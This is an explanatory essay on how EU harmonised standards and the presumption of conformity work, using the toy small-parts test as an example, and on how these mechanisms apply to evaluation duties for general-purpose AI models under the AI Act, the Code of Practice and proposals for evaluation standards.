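# Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity for evaluating general-purpose AI models

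## How EU product law turns legal requirements into technical standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes, at the European Commission's request, to support an EU law. Firms do not have to follow it. Once the Commission cites the standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal of the EU, a firm that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The EU regulates toys, machinery, lifts, radio equipment and much else this way.

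The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, extends this approach to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. Companies that offer the most capable of these models must evaluate what the models can do or tend to do, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These evaluations are new, and their methods change within months. People who work on evaluation disagree about whether standards bodies should set the methods now. Much of that disagreement depends on details of how standards work for ordinary products, and toys show those details most clearly.

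### A toy, a throat and a cylinder

The legal rule on choking is short. As the European Commission (2023) worded it in its proposal for a new toy law, toys clearly intended for children under 36 months, and any parts that come off them, must be "of such dimensions as to prevent them being swallowed or inhaled". A 2009 directive, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) repeals, already barred small parts from toys for this age group.

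A toy maker who reads that sentence knows what result to achieve but cannot tell, for example, whether a button 30 millimetres wide is small enough to swallow. The answer is in EN 71-1, the part of the European toy standard that covers mechanical and physical properties. A tester first puts the toy through a set of specified tests. Any part that comes off must then not fit into the "small parts cylinder", according to the European Commission's guidance on plush toys. *Small Parts Regulations and Warnings in the European Union*, an online guide by Compliance Gate, says the cylinder is about 57 millimetres high and 32 across and imitates the throat of a three-year-old. Centexbel, a Belgian textile research centre, adds that the tester may not squeeze the part and must consider it in any orientation. The 30-millimetre button fits into the cylinder, so the toy fails if the button comes off during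 the tests.

With the cylinder, laboratories in Porto and Tallinn should get the same result for the same loose button, which they might not if each had to judge for itself what a toddler can swallow. The people who wrote the standard had to decide that a tube of this size represents small children's throats well enough. That decision is not in the legal text, but toy makers have relied on it since.

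A toy could pass the cylinder test and still break any of the neighbouring rules in the Commission's proposal, which cover strangulation, objects that block the nose and mouth from outside, and objects that wedge in the mouth or pharynx. The standard also leaves some judgement in the test itself, since the Commission's guidance lets the manufacturer decide how many samples to examine.

### How the EU came to legislate this way

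European lawmakers once wrote the technical detail into the law. The European Commission calls this the "Old Approach" in its general handbook on product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), and says it produced long, unwieldy texts. Until 1986, the member states also had to agree on these texts unanimously.

In the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, the Court of Justice held that a member state could keep out goods from another member state only if they failed to meet "essential requirements". The drafters of EU law concluded that legislation therefore needed to contain only those requirements, and on 7 May 1985 the Council of Ministers approved the New Approach on that basis. Legislation would state the essential requirements, preferably as performance or functions, and standards bodies would supply the technical specifications. Products made to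 those specifications would benefit from a presumption of conformity, but manufacturers could still use other methods if they were ready to prove that their products met the requirements. Some 27 directives followed this model, compared with roughly 700 traditional directives for industrial products, though each of the 27 covered far more products.

Under the Blue Guide, the method suits only fields where lawmakers can separate essential requirements from technical specifications. The products must also be similar enough for common requirements to apply to all of them, and the product area or the hazards must be "suitable for standardisation". Toys easily meet these conditions because hazards such as choking are well understood and change little over time. It is much less clear that general-purpose AI models do.

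Essential requirements and standards did not create enough trust between national authorities, which still had to admit goods they had not checked. The EU therefore added common procedures for checking products, and in 2008 it combined these elements in the New Legislative Framework. One regulation in the framework created the legal basis for accreditation (official confirmation that a testing body is competent) and market surveillance (monitoring and enforcement for products already on sale). A companion decision supplied model provisions for future product laws.

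The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which has applied since the start of 2013, sets the rules for standard-setting. An amendment of December 2022 changed who may take the decisive votes. A larger change is under way. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, reported that the Commission planned to present revisions of the Regulation and the 2008 framework in the third quarter of 2026.

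### From legal requirement to citation

Three European standardisation organisations can write harmonised standards: CEN, which covers most fields, CENELEC, which covers electrotechnical matters, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC work through national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Firms, universities, consumer groups and public authorities send experts to take part. The Commission requests the standards, monitors the work and assesses the result, but does not write the text.

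**Essential requirements.** Legislators first write the essential requirements into the law. According to the European Commission's Blue Guide, these requirements set out results to attain or hazards to deal with, but do not specify technical solutions. They must be precise enough to bind firms by themselves, so that an authority can judge a product even where no standard exists. One intended benefit is that legislators need not amend the law each time technology changes, because authorities judge a product by the technical know-how available when the firm puts it on the market.

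**Standardisation request.** Next the Commission formally asks one or more of the three organisations for standards. Under the EU's standardisation Regulation, it sets a deadline and specifies what the standards must cover. Before adopting the request, it must consult the organisations, a committee of member states, and the consumer, environmental, social and small-business groups that receive EU funding for standards work. The organisations then have one month to say whether they accept. They may refuse, because standardisation is formally a private activity.

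A technical committee of experts drafts the text. For artificial intelligence this is JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The Regulation requires European standards to be market-driven, take the public interest into account and be based on consensus. The European Commission follows the drafting closely through officials who attend meetings and explain the law but have no vote. Seven were registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry into the making of AI standards that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025.

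When the draft is mature enough, the standards bodies open it to comment in a public enquiry. Any stakeholder can read it and send objections, including people who had no seat on the committee. This is the main formal opportunity for outsiders to influence the technical content.

**Formal vote.** Only the national standards bodies decide whether to adopt the text. The 2022 amendment requires each European organisation to let only these bodies' representatives decide whether to accept a Commission request, take up the new work it needs, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. Companies have no vote, even though their engineers may have drafted most of the clauses. After adoption, every national body must publish the European text unchanged as a national standard and withdraw conflicting national standards.

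The finished standard goes to the Commission, which compares it with the request and the law. The Commission described its reviewers' checklist in its reply to the Ombudsman. The wording has to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests have to be appropriate and reproducible so that anyone can verify compliance objectively. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the firm. The standard should also avoid interpreting the law.

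The limits of this review are somewhat unclear. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it must ensure that a standard offers a guaranteed level of protection, but also that it has no power to interfere in the technical content as long as the procedure is correct and the text matches the legal requirements. These statements are compatible for the small parts cylinder, but when a standard's whole value depends on whether a technical test measures the right thing, it is difficult to see how a reviewer could judge the level of protection without judging the technical content.

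If a harmonised standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish its reference in the Official Journal "without delay". The Commission acts by formal decision and can also refuse publication or attach restrictions. The presumption of conformity starts only when the reference is published.

The gap between a standard's adoption and its citation in the Official Journal matters to firms. The testing company SGS prepares its clients for this gap in *EN 71 Toy Standards to be Revised in 2025* (2025). Under a request that SGS dates to October 2022, nearly all the EN 71 standards were due for revision, with adoption due by 25 October 2025. SGS sorts them into projects still in CEN's procedures, standards that CEN has published, and standards whose references have appeared in the Official Journal. Clients can buy and apply a standard once CEN has published it, but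 it gives no presumption of conformity until its reference appears in the Official Journal.

SGS, like many in industry, calls a standard "harmonized" only if it has been cited in the Official Journal. Under the Regulation, a standard is harmonised once a European standardisation organisation has adopted it at the Commission's request for the application of an EU product law, even if it is never cited. A firm can therefore comply fully with an uncited harmonised standard and gain no legal advantage from it.

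### The annex that ties clauses to the law

A standard may include provisions that the law does not require, so readers need to know which clauses serve which legal requirements. This information is usually in an annex at the back, labelled ZA, ZB or ZZ. In a toy standard, for instance, the annex would match the clause on small parts to the legal requirement on swallowing and inhaling. A clause that dealt only with matters outside the law would have no corresponding legal requirement.

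In its Blue Guide, the European Commission treats the annex as setting the scope and limits of the presumption of conformity. Manufacturers need to know which legal duties they have met by following the standard, and inspectors need to know which duties to treat as met. Neither can tell unless the standard shows it, and a vague or wrong indication may itself be a ground for challenging the standard. The presumption covers only the mapped clauses because there is nothing else it could apply to.

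A firm that wants only the presumption of conformity can apply just the clauses that the annex maps to legal requirements, but a firm that wants a certificate of full conformity with the standard has to apply every clause. If a standard covers only part of a requirement, the presumption covers only that part. An international standard from ISO or IEC, the two main worldwide standards bodies, gives no presumption even when the European version copies it almost word for word, because the international text lacks the annex and the European one may contain changes that bring it into line with EU law.

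The standards bodies declare which legal requirements they intend a standard to cover, but the standard gives a presumption of conformity with those requirements only once the Commission cites it. If the Commission later withdraws the reference, the presumption ends, but anyone may still use the standard as an ordinary technical document.

### What the presumption does for a firm

The presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof from the firm to whoever doubts that its product complies. If a teddy bear maker follows the cited parts of EN 71 and shows that the bear passed the specified tests for choking, an inspector has to accept that it meets the requirements those clauses cover, unless the inspector can show what is wrong. A maker may instead use its own method, which may be better, but it then has to prove in its technical file that the method achieves what the law demands, for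 instance through a deeper risk assessment or a comparison with the standard to find the gaps.

Under some EU laws, including the one on toys, applying harmonised standards can also give manufacturers a wider choice of procedures for assessing conformity, and sometimes lets them avoid an outside assessor altogether. In such cases, the standard replaces much of the scrutiny that an independent body would have given.

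Authorities can rebut the presumption of conformity. According to the Blue Guide, if a member state acts against a product that complies with a harmonised standard and the action proves justified, the Commission has to start a challenge to the standard itself. Compliance with a standard is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

Manufacturers who rely on the presumption must still identify every hazard of their product before they look for standards that deal with each one. The Commission explains in its Blue Guide that a product may carry risks that the standard does not consider, and that one standard need not cover every requirement even of the law for which it was written. KAN's *Presumption of conformity* likewise warns users of standards that publication in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect. For example,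 a teddy bear with a heating element in its stomach would pass the cylinder test just as an ordinary bear does, because the test does not consider heat.

Use of the standard remains voluntary. According to the European Commission's public page *Harmonised standards*, firms are "free to choose another technical solution". In practice, this freedom is less useful than it sounds. Centexbel, whose business includes testing, wrongly describes EN 71-1 as legally mandatory. The mistake is understandable, because the standard offers a known price and a known result, while a firm that chooses another solution has to argue its case with an inspector.

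### Design, performance, test method, process

Standards serve different purposes. The European Union's definition of a technical specification covers product characteristics, performance levels, test methods, production processes and procedures for assessing conformity. For AI evaluation, it helps to distinguish four kinds of standard. The clauses in the table are illustrative and not quoted from any actual standard.

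| Kind of standard | What it fixes | A clause for a teddy bear's eye | A clause for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Features of the product | Embroider the eye; use no buttons | Place a filter of a given type on the model's outputs |
| Performance | A level the product must reach | The eye stays on under a pull of a stated force | The model refuses a stated share of a set of dangerous requests |
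| Test method | How to measure | Grip the eye in this way, pull for this long, try any loose part in the cylinder | Give the model these tasks, with these tools and this many attempts, and score the answers in this way |
| Management process | What the firm must do and record | Sample every batch and investigate complaints | Assess risks before release and keep a record of the decision |

One standard can contain both a test method and a performance level. Under the small parts rule in EN 71-1, a laboratory puts a toy through the specified tests and then checks whether any loose part fits in a cylinder. The performance level is that none may fit. The laboratory needs that level to decide whether the toy passes, and without a shared test method, two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same toy.

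The four kinds of standard also fail in different ways. A design standard becomes outdated when someone finds a better design, which is one reason the 1985 reformers preferred to write the legal requirements in terms of performance and function. A performance standard needs agreement on how good is good enough, which is partly a political choice that measurement cannot settle. A test method can be reproducible and still have poor validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what people think it measures. For example, a test cylinder twice as wide as a child's throat would give consistent results but misidentify which objects a child could choke on. A process standard has the weakest link to the outcome, because a firm can follow and document every step and still sell a dangerous product.

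EU product law has long made room for process standards. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies adopted the ISO 9000 series on quality assurance, and EU lawmakers built it into the procedures for checking products. The reasons for using process standards are even stronger for AI. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that could seriously harm health or fundamental rights. It accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every such system, so it asks for general requirements on how providers choose metrics and thresholds and how they show that the choice was appropriate. It also says that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, because it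 has no requirements for a firm to comply with.

The European Commission has rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international process standard for managing AI within an organisation, although building on it could have saved JTC 21 much work. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had compared the standard with the AI Act's rule on quality management and found it unsuitable, because the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in what the management system is for. According to the Joint Research Centre, existing international work mostly protects the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the people whom the AI might harm. A firm could therefore run its management system well and still not manage the risks the Act covers.

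Process standards conflict somewhat with the Commission's own checklist, under which requirements should apply to the product and not the firm, because a process standard applies to the firm almost by definition. The AI Act's duty to evaluate general-purpose models also falls on the firm, since it obliges the provider to carry out tests, and the phrase "standardised protocols and tools" describes test methods more naturally than anything else in the table. If a standard for test methods were cited in the Official Journal, a provider could use it to claim that it had tested its model properly, but the standard would not settle which results are acceptable. Someone would still have to set a pass mark, which the cylinder standard includes, or decide that the law can do without one.

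## What the AI Act provides for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act sets no pass mark for general-purpose AI models. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, to evaluate those models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the provision, shows that the evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things. Article 55(1)(b) also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". Neither point states how much risk is acceptable or what result should keep a model off the market.

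Most providers do not have this duty. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also draw up technical documentation, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). Models with systemic risk do not qualify for that exemption, and their providers must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), though the provider may argue otherwise. The technical documentation must cover the testing process and the results of any evaluation. A smaller firm without the open-source exemption must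 therefore record what its tests found, but it doesn't have to use standardised protocols.

A company cannot avoid the duty by keeping a very capable model in-house. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into one of its own systems and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses that affect nobody's rights does not cover models with systemic risk.

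### "Standardised" and "state of the art"

A lawyer could take "standardised" to mean that a standards body such as CEN has written the protocol, or only that testers follow a fixed, written procedure so that others can repeat the test and compare results.

The looser meaning fits the rest of the Act better. The duty took effect in August 2025, when no European standard for evaluating these models existed, so under the strict meaning every provider would have been in breach from the first day. Article 55(2) also lets providers comply by means other than a standard, which would make little sense if Article 55(1) made standards compulsory. Annex XI requires providers to document results from "available public evaluation protocols and tools" or from other methodologies.

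The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which requests standards for high-risk AI systems, defines "state of the art" as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and is "accepted as good practice in technology". This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "newest and best", since it does not necessarily include the latest research if that research is still experimental.

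If that definition also governed Article 55, the two halves of the phrase would mean nearly the same thing, since both would require settled methods. Such methods would be hard to find, because much of what evaluators do with the most capable models is recent and still disputed. The wording also gives reason to doubt that the definition carries over. For high-risk systems, Article 8 refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and Article 55 omits those two words. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could reasonably argue that legislators wanted more from the makers of the most capable models and required the best methods available on the day of the test. A provider could just as reasonably reply that the omission is a drafting accident.

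Whichever meaning prevails, the two words still conflict over time. Suppose a standard fixed a set of two hundred hacking tasks, the software tools a model may use, and ten attempts per task. Laboratories could then compare models and check each other's figures. Suppose testers learned a year later that better tools and a hundred attempts per task bring out much more ability from the same model. Laboratories that kept to the standard would get comparable results that understate what the model can do, while those that changed their method would get more accurate results that could not be compared with the previous year's. Toy testers do not face this choice because the size of children's throats does not change from year to year.

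Adversarial testing makes the conflict worse because attackers improvise, while a tester who works through a published list of attacks will mostly check for weaknesses that the provider has already fixed.

One solution would be a standard that sets out how a provider chooses, justifies and documents its tests but does not specify the tests. This would be a process standard, with the weakness described earlier. It is also doubtful that it would supply the "protocols and tools" that Article 55 mentions, though it might be as much as anyone could keep up to date.

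### Article 40 and the words "as applicable"

Article 40 applies the presumption of conformity to both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models, although it is in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. As with toys, the presumption extends only to the requirements a standard covers, so a provider that followed a cited standard on adversarial testing would not be presumed to meet its duty to report incidents.

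Under Article 40(2), the Commission must ask the standards bodies for standards covering all the requirements for high-risk systems "without undue delay", and for standards covering the obligations for models "as applicable". The Act does not define "as applicable". It could mean that the Commission should send a request wherever the obligations lend themselves to standards. The Commission has acted as though the phrase lets it decide when, and perhaps whether, to send one, and the wording does not clearly rule that out.

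The firmest instruction about models in Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standardisation work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, rather than on their safety.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended Article 40(2) to require the Commission to request standards that help firms comply with the AI Act and other product laws at the same time. This duty concerns only high-risk systems. The amending law kept the words "as applicable" in Article 40(2) and did not change Article 41, Article 53, Article 55 or the Commission's powers over models.

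### Code, then standard, then something else

Article 53(4) sets out how providers may show compliance with the duties that apply to all general-purpose AI models, and Article 55(2) repeats these rules for models with systemic risk. Providers may rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". Compliance with a European harmonised standard gives them the presumption of conformity. Providers that use neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

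The sequence is short, but two of its phrases need care.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as amended to 27 July 2026, the Code's role ends when a standard "is published", but it is not obvious who has to publish it. If publication by CEN were enough, providers could have neither the Code nor the standard to rely on in the months before citation. Under Recital 117, in the copy kept online by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, compliance with a standard gives the presumption once the standard is published and the AI Office has judged it suitable to cover the obligations. This suggests a more sensible reading, in which the Code lasts at least until then. If the first standard covers only evaluation, providers could presumably still rely on the Code for everything else, but neither article states this.

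The other phrase is "approved code of practice". In 2024 the Act let the Commission approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision that member states vote on in committee, and give it "general validity within the Union", as *Article 56 codes of practice*, a copy of the original wording, shows. The 2026 amendment removed that power but left the word "approved" in Articles 53 and 55. The legislators explained in a recital that providers should be able to rely on any code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, so "approved" now has to mean that. (The recital cites Article 54(2), which is about providers' representatives in the EU. That looks like a slip for Article 55(2).)

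The amendment also changed who assesses whether a code covers the obligations. Originally the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, did this together. Now the Commission does it, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes its conclusion. The procedure is now quicker and less formal, and the member states no longer vote on approval.

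Article 56 lets the Commission set common rules by implementing act if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or is assessed as inadequate. The Commission has endorsed the Code of Practice, so this power is not in use, though it could become relevant if a later review found the code inadequate.

### When the Commission may write the specifications itself

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts when suitable standards are missing. Under Article 41, they can cover the obligations for models and the requirements for high-risk systems, and they give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard.

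The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has first asked the standards bodies for a standard and one of four conditions holds: no standards body accepted the request, the standards did not arrive by the deadline, they do not adequately address fundamental rights, or they do not comply with the request. There must also be no suitable standard that is already cited or due to be cited within a reasonable period. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

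Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications for models only after a request to the standards bodies has failed. Someone who thinks standards bodies are the wrong people to write model evaluations might prefer the Commission to write them, but it would still have to ask the standards bodies first.

Providers can depart from common specifications, but they must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent. This is stricter than the requirement in Articles 53 and 55 that a provider relying on no standard or code show "adequate" means of compliance, because the provider's method is judged against the specifications. In the inquiry into AI standards described earlier, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it would consider common specifications to replace deficient standards. The question concerned the standards now being prepared for high-risk systems.

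These are the four routes, with their position in October 2026:

| Route | Who writes the method | Legal effect for the provider | Open for model evaluation now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard, cited in the Official Journal | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity with the obligations it covers; the AI Office has to show any breach | No; there is no standard |
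| Common specifications | The Commission, by implementing act | The same presumption; a provider that departs from them must justify an equivalent solution | No; a request must first have failed |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, with stakeholders; the Commission assesses whether it is adequate | The provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a standard replaces it; no presumption | Yes |
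| The provider's own method | The provider | No presumption; the provider must demonstrate that its means are adequate, and the Commission assesses them | Yes |

### What a provider gets from the Code

The Code gives no presumption of conformity. Until 2026 readers had to infer this from Articles 53 and 55, which use the word "presumption" for standards and the weaker "may rely on" for codes. The European Parliament and Council have since made it explicit. They justified dropping the approval procedure by stating that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

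In its public FAQ on AI standards, the European Commission draws the same comparison between harmonised standards and the Code. It calls both practical tools for complying with the Act, and describes the presumption of conformity as an added benefit "unique to harmonised standards". Common specifications also carry the presumption, so "unique" is not strictly accurate, but the Code does not carry it.

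The AI Office might suspect that a provider tested its model's knowledge of biological weapons too gently, making the model look safer than it was. If the provider had followed a cited standard, the AI Office would have to show that the provider still fell short of Article 55. If the provider had followed the Code, it could offer that as evidence, and the AI Office could find the evidence insufficient without first overturning a presumption. If the provider had used its own method, it would have to explain the method from the beginning and persuade the AI Office that it was adequate.

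In practice the Code may protect a careful provider nearly as well as a standard would. The Commission judged it adequate, and would look inconsistent if it then fined a company for following it. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, the Commission told reporters that signatories can expect a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. When it sets a fine, the Commission must also take into account the provider's commitments under a code.

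This protection is weakest where the Code leaves most to the provider's judgement. Evaluation is one such area, because the Code calls for rigorous, state-of-the-art tests without specifying which ones. Even if a signatory and the AI Office interpret the Code the same way, they can disagree about whether a particular test was good enough. A standard that specified the test would settle that disagreement in the provider's favour, at least until someone showed that the test was bad.

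### Two requests, neither for models

The Commission has sent two requests to CEN and CENELEC under its AI legislation. Both concern high-risk systems.

The European Commission adopted its first standardisation request, C(2023)3215, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. That request was based on the Commission's proposal for the Act, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added that chapter during the negotiations. The second request, C(2025)3871, dates from 23 June 2025, when the chapter was already law and its duties were about to take effect. The Commission nonetheless kept the scope of the first request and updated it to the final text of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) treats the second request, under the number M/613, as an amendment to the first, M/593, but legally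 the second request repealed and replaced the first.

The 2025 request lists ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The standards have to give technical detail for Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, which all concern high-risk systems. The request does not cover Articles 53 or 55, or the work on energy-efficient models that Article 40(2) calls for. It expires on 28 February 2027.

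Some of this work might still help model providers, whose engineers could borrow the test methods in a standard on accuracy or robustness. But the annex that links each clause of the standard to the law will refer only to the high-risk articles, so following the standard would create no presumption that a provider meets its duties under Article 55. The tests also have different aims, because accuracy in the request means how well a system performs the task it was designed for, while an evaluator looking for systemic risk often wants to know what a model can do that nobody designed it for.

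There seems to be no third request. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported for the news service MLex that the Commission had put off standards for models until it had tested the Code and received feedback on its use. The delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, though that date is a journalist's estimate and the Commission could move sooner. The Commission's FAQ still describes the standards now in development as specific to high-risk systems.

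### How the rules for models depart from ordinary product law

The chapter on models borrows the presumption of conformity from product law and leaves out most of what normally surrounds it.

The AI Act does not require a general-purpose AI model to carry a CE marking or be approved by an outside body before release. By contrast, a toy maker must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and put the CE marking on the toy, declaring that it meets EU law, before selling it. High-risk AI systems go through a similar procedure, and for some of them an outside body has to check the result. The Act's section on conformity assessment, certificates and registration is in the chapter on high-risk systems, and the chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent. A provider with a new model notifies the Commission if the model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, evaluates it, documents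 the work and releases it. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing, but only "as appropriate".

For some products, following a harmonised standard lets the manufacturer skip an outside assessment. Providers of general-purpose AI models don't need one, so a presumption of conformity would help them mainly if the AI Office later asked questions.

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office, whereas national authorities inspect toys in each member state. The 2026 amendment extended the AI Office's exclusive remit to AI systems that a model's developer, or another company in its group, builds on that model, with exceptions for fields such as law enforcement and banking.

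Having one supervisor avoids 27 different opinions about one model, but it also removes a safeguard. For toys, justified action by a national authority can oblige the Commission to challenge a standard it has cited. For models, the Commission would both cite the standard and enforce the law, and it has already judged the Code adequate. A member state may still formally object to a standard, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to risks, but neither routinely inspects models.

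Articles 53 and 55 apply to what the provider does, including whether it tests, records, mitigates and reports, whereas the cylinder test applies to the toy itself. A provider can therefore break the law with a harmless model if it never evaluated the model properly. It might also do everything the Act requires and still release a model that turns out to be dangerous in a way that nobody's methods could have detected. A presumption under Article 40 would mean that the provider had carried out its duties, not that the model is safe, though customers, and perhaps some officials, could easily misread it as a finding of safety.

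Under Article 92, the AI Office may, after consulting the Board, evaluate a model itself if the documents it has obtained from the provider are not enough to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model through its API or by other technical means, including the source code. Before requesting access, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

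If an evaluation under Article 92 raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation measures. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 92 does not tie the AI Office to the method the provider used, even if that method came from a cited standard. By contrast, a toy inspector who doubts a manufacturer's result normally repeats the same test with the same cylinder. The AI Office could try harder to bring out the model's abilities, find a dangerous one that the standard test missed, and use the finding to rebut the presumption. This is potentially the scheme's strongest check on a bad standard.

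The check depends on the AI Office having people who can do such work. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council called for enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise" and added a provision that the AI Office must receive adequate resources. Both are subject to the ordinary budget procedure, so neither guarantees a particular sum.

### Enforcement since August 2026

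The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

The duties bound providers for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its supervisory powers, including those under Article 92, and its power to fine began to apply on 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the duties, withholding information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or refusing access to a model for evaluation. The Commission's stated priorities for 2026 included procedural rules for general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

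The 2026 amendment left these dates alone while it postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The legislators gave late standards as one reason for the delay. The result is slightly perverse, because providers of high-risk systems, whose standards are in draft, have more time, while providers of general-purpose models, whose standards nobody has requested, already face fines. The Code explains much of the difference, since it gives model providers a document to work from and high-risk systems have nothing comparable.

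The same amendment gave the AI Office far more detailed powers over AI systems than it has over models. When it investigates a system within its remit, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model, its officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover to compel cooperation. The section on supervising models gives no power to inspect premises. Officials would have to request the laboratory notes behind a model evaluation in writing, unless they had already found them while investigating the chatbot.

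## The case for writing evaluation standards now

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers for inadequate model evaluations, but no European standard describes how these evaluations should be done. Some researchers want experts to start writing such standards now, while the methods are still changing, because the legal duty already applies and standards take a long time to write.

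Few people who argue for evaluation standards ask specifically for a harmonised standard. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) makes the fullest version of the argument. Its authors, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, work at RAND, an American research organisation, and Interface, a European think tank. They pointed out that the EU had made evaluations compulsory although "no standards exist to date to promote their quality or legitimacy". They proposed a taskforce of independent researchers inside the AI Act's own institutions, which would publish standards and update them about once a year. They mentioned CEN and CENELEC only as an alternative place to do this work.

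Vanschoren (2025) calls for standard procedures for running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. He wrote the study as an outside expert for the Joint Research Centre, whose editors stress that it is not the Commission's position. His main concern was how to decide which models carry systemic risk. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) urged CEN and CENELEC to state explicitly how their standards apply to general-purpose models, in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) defend AI standards in general in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, but focus mostly on AI systems.

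These researchers propose different bodies to draft the standards, which matters legally because a taskforce's text would not by itself create a presumption of conformity. But the reasons for starting early are much the same whichever body does the drafting.

### Every provider chooses its own test

Bisconti and Galisai write that without standards, "every provider would need to invent its own proof of adequacy". Assessors would also have to learn an unfamiliar kind of evidence for each company.

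Suppose two companies have equally able models that each solve a given hacking task on one try in ten. One company allows a single attempt per task and reports a success rate of 10 per cent. The other allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, its model fails all ten about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the company reports about 65 per cent. Both figures are accurate, but the AI Office could easily conclude that one model is far more dangerous than the other.

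Real evaluations vary in similar ways. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which question wording and test structure substantially changed the results, and a study in which the same test gave noisy results over ten runs. They also criticise Meta's safety evaluation of Llama 3, which tested whether the model would comply with requests for harmful content but did not account for people cheaply removing its safeguards with some further training.

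The problem grows when the AI Office tests a model that the provider has already evaluated. Paskov and colleagues therefore want evaluations to have "portability", meaning that different institutions can run the same evaluation on their own equipment. Without it, if the AI Office doubts a provider's result and runs its own test, it may end up with a second result that it cannot compare with the first.

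This is a good argument for common reporting rules. It is less clearly an argument for a common test, because the AI Office could interpret the 10 and 65 per cent figures correctly if both companies had to state how many attempts they allowed.

### Starting before the methods settle

Standards usually take about three years to develop, according to Pouget and Zuhdi. The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in 2023, and a Council of the EU working document projected the first of them for late 2026. If the Commission waits for evaluation methods to mature before it requests a standard, providers will then work without one for several more years.

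The Commission can also let a committee start drafting while the science develops, and still refuse to cite the standard if it is poor. But drafting would take time away from evaluations, because the few people who could write a good standard are the same people who run them. Paskov and colleagues warn that standards could create enough extra work to deter new evaluators and discourage experiments with better methods.

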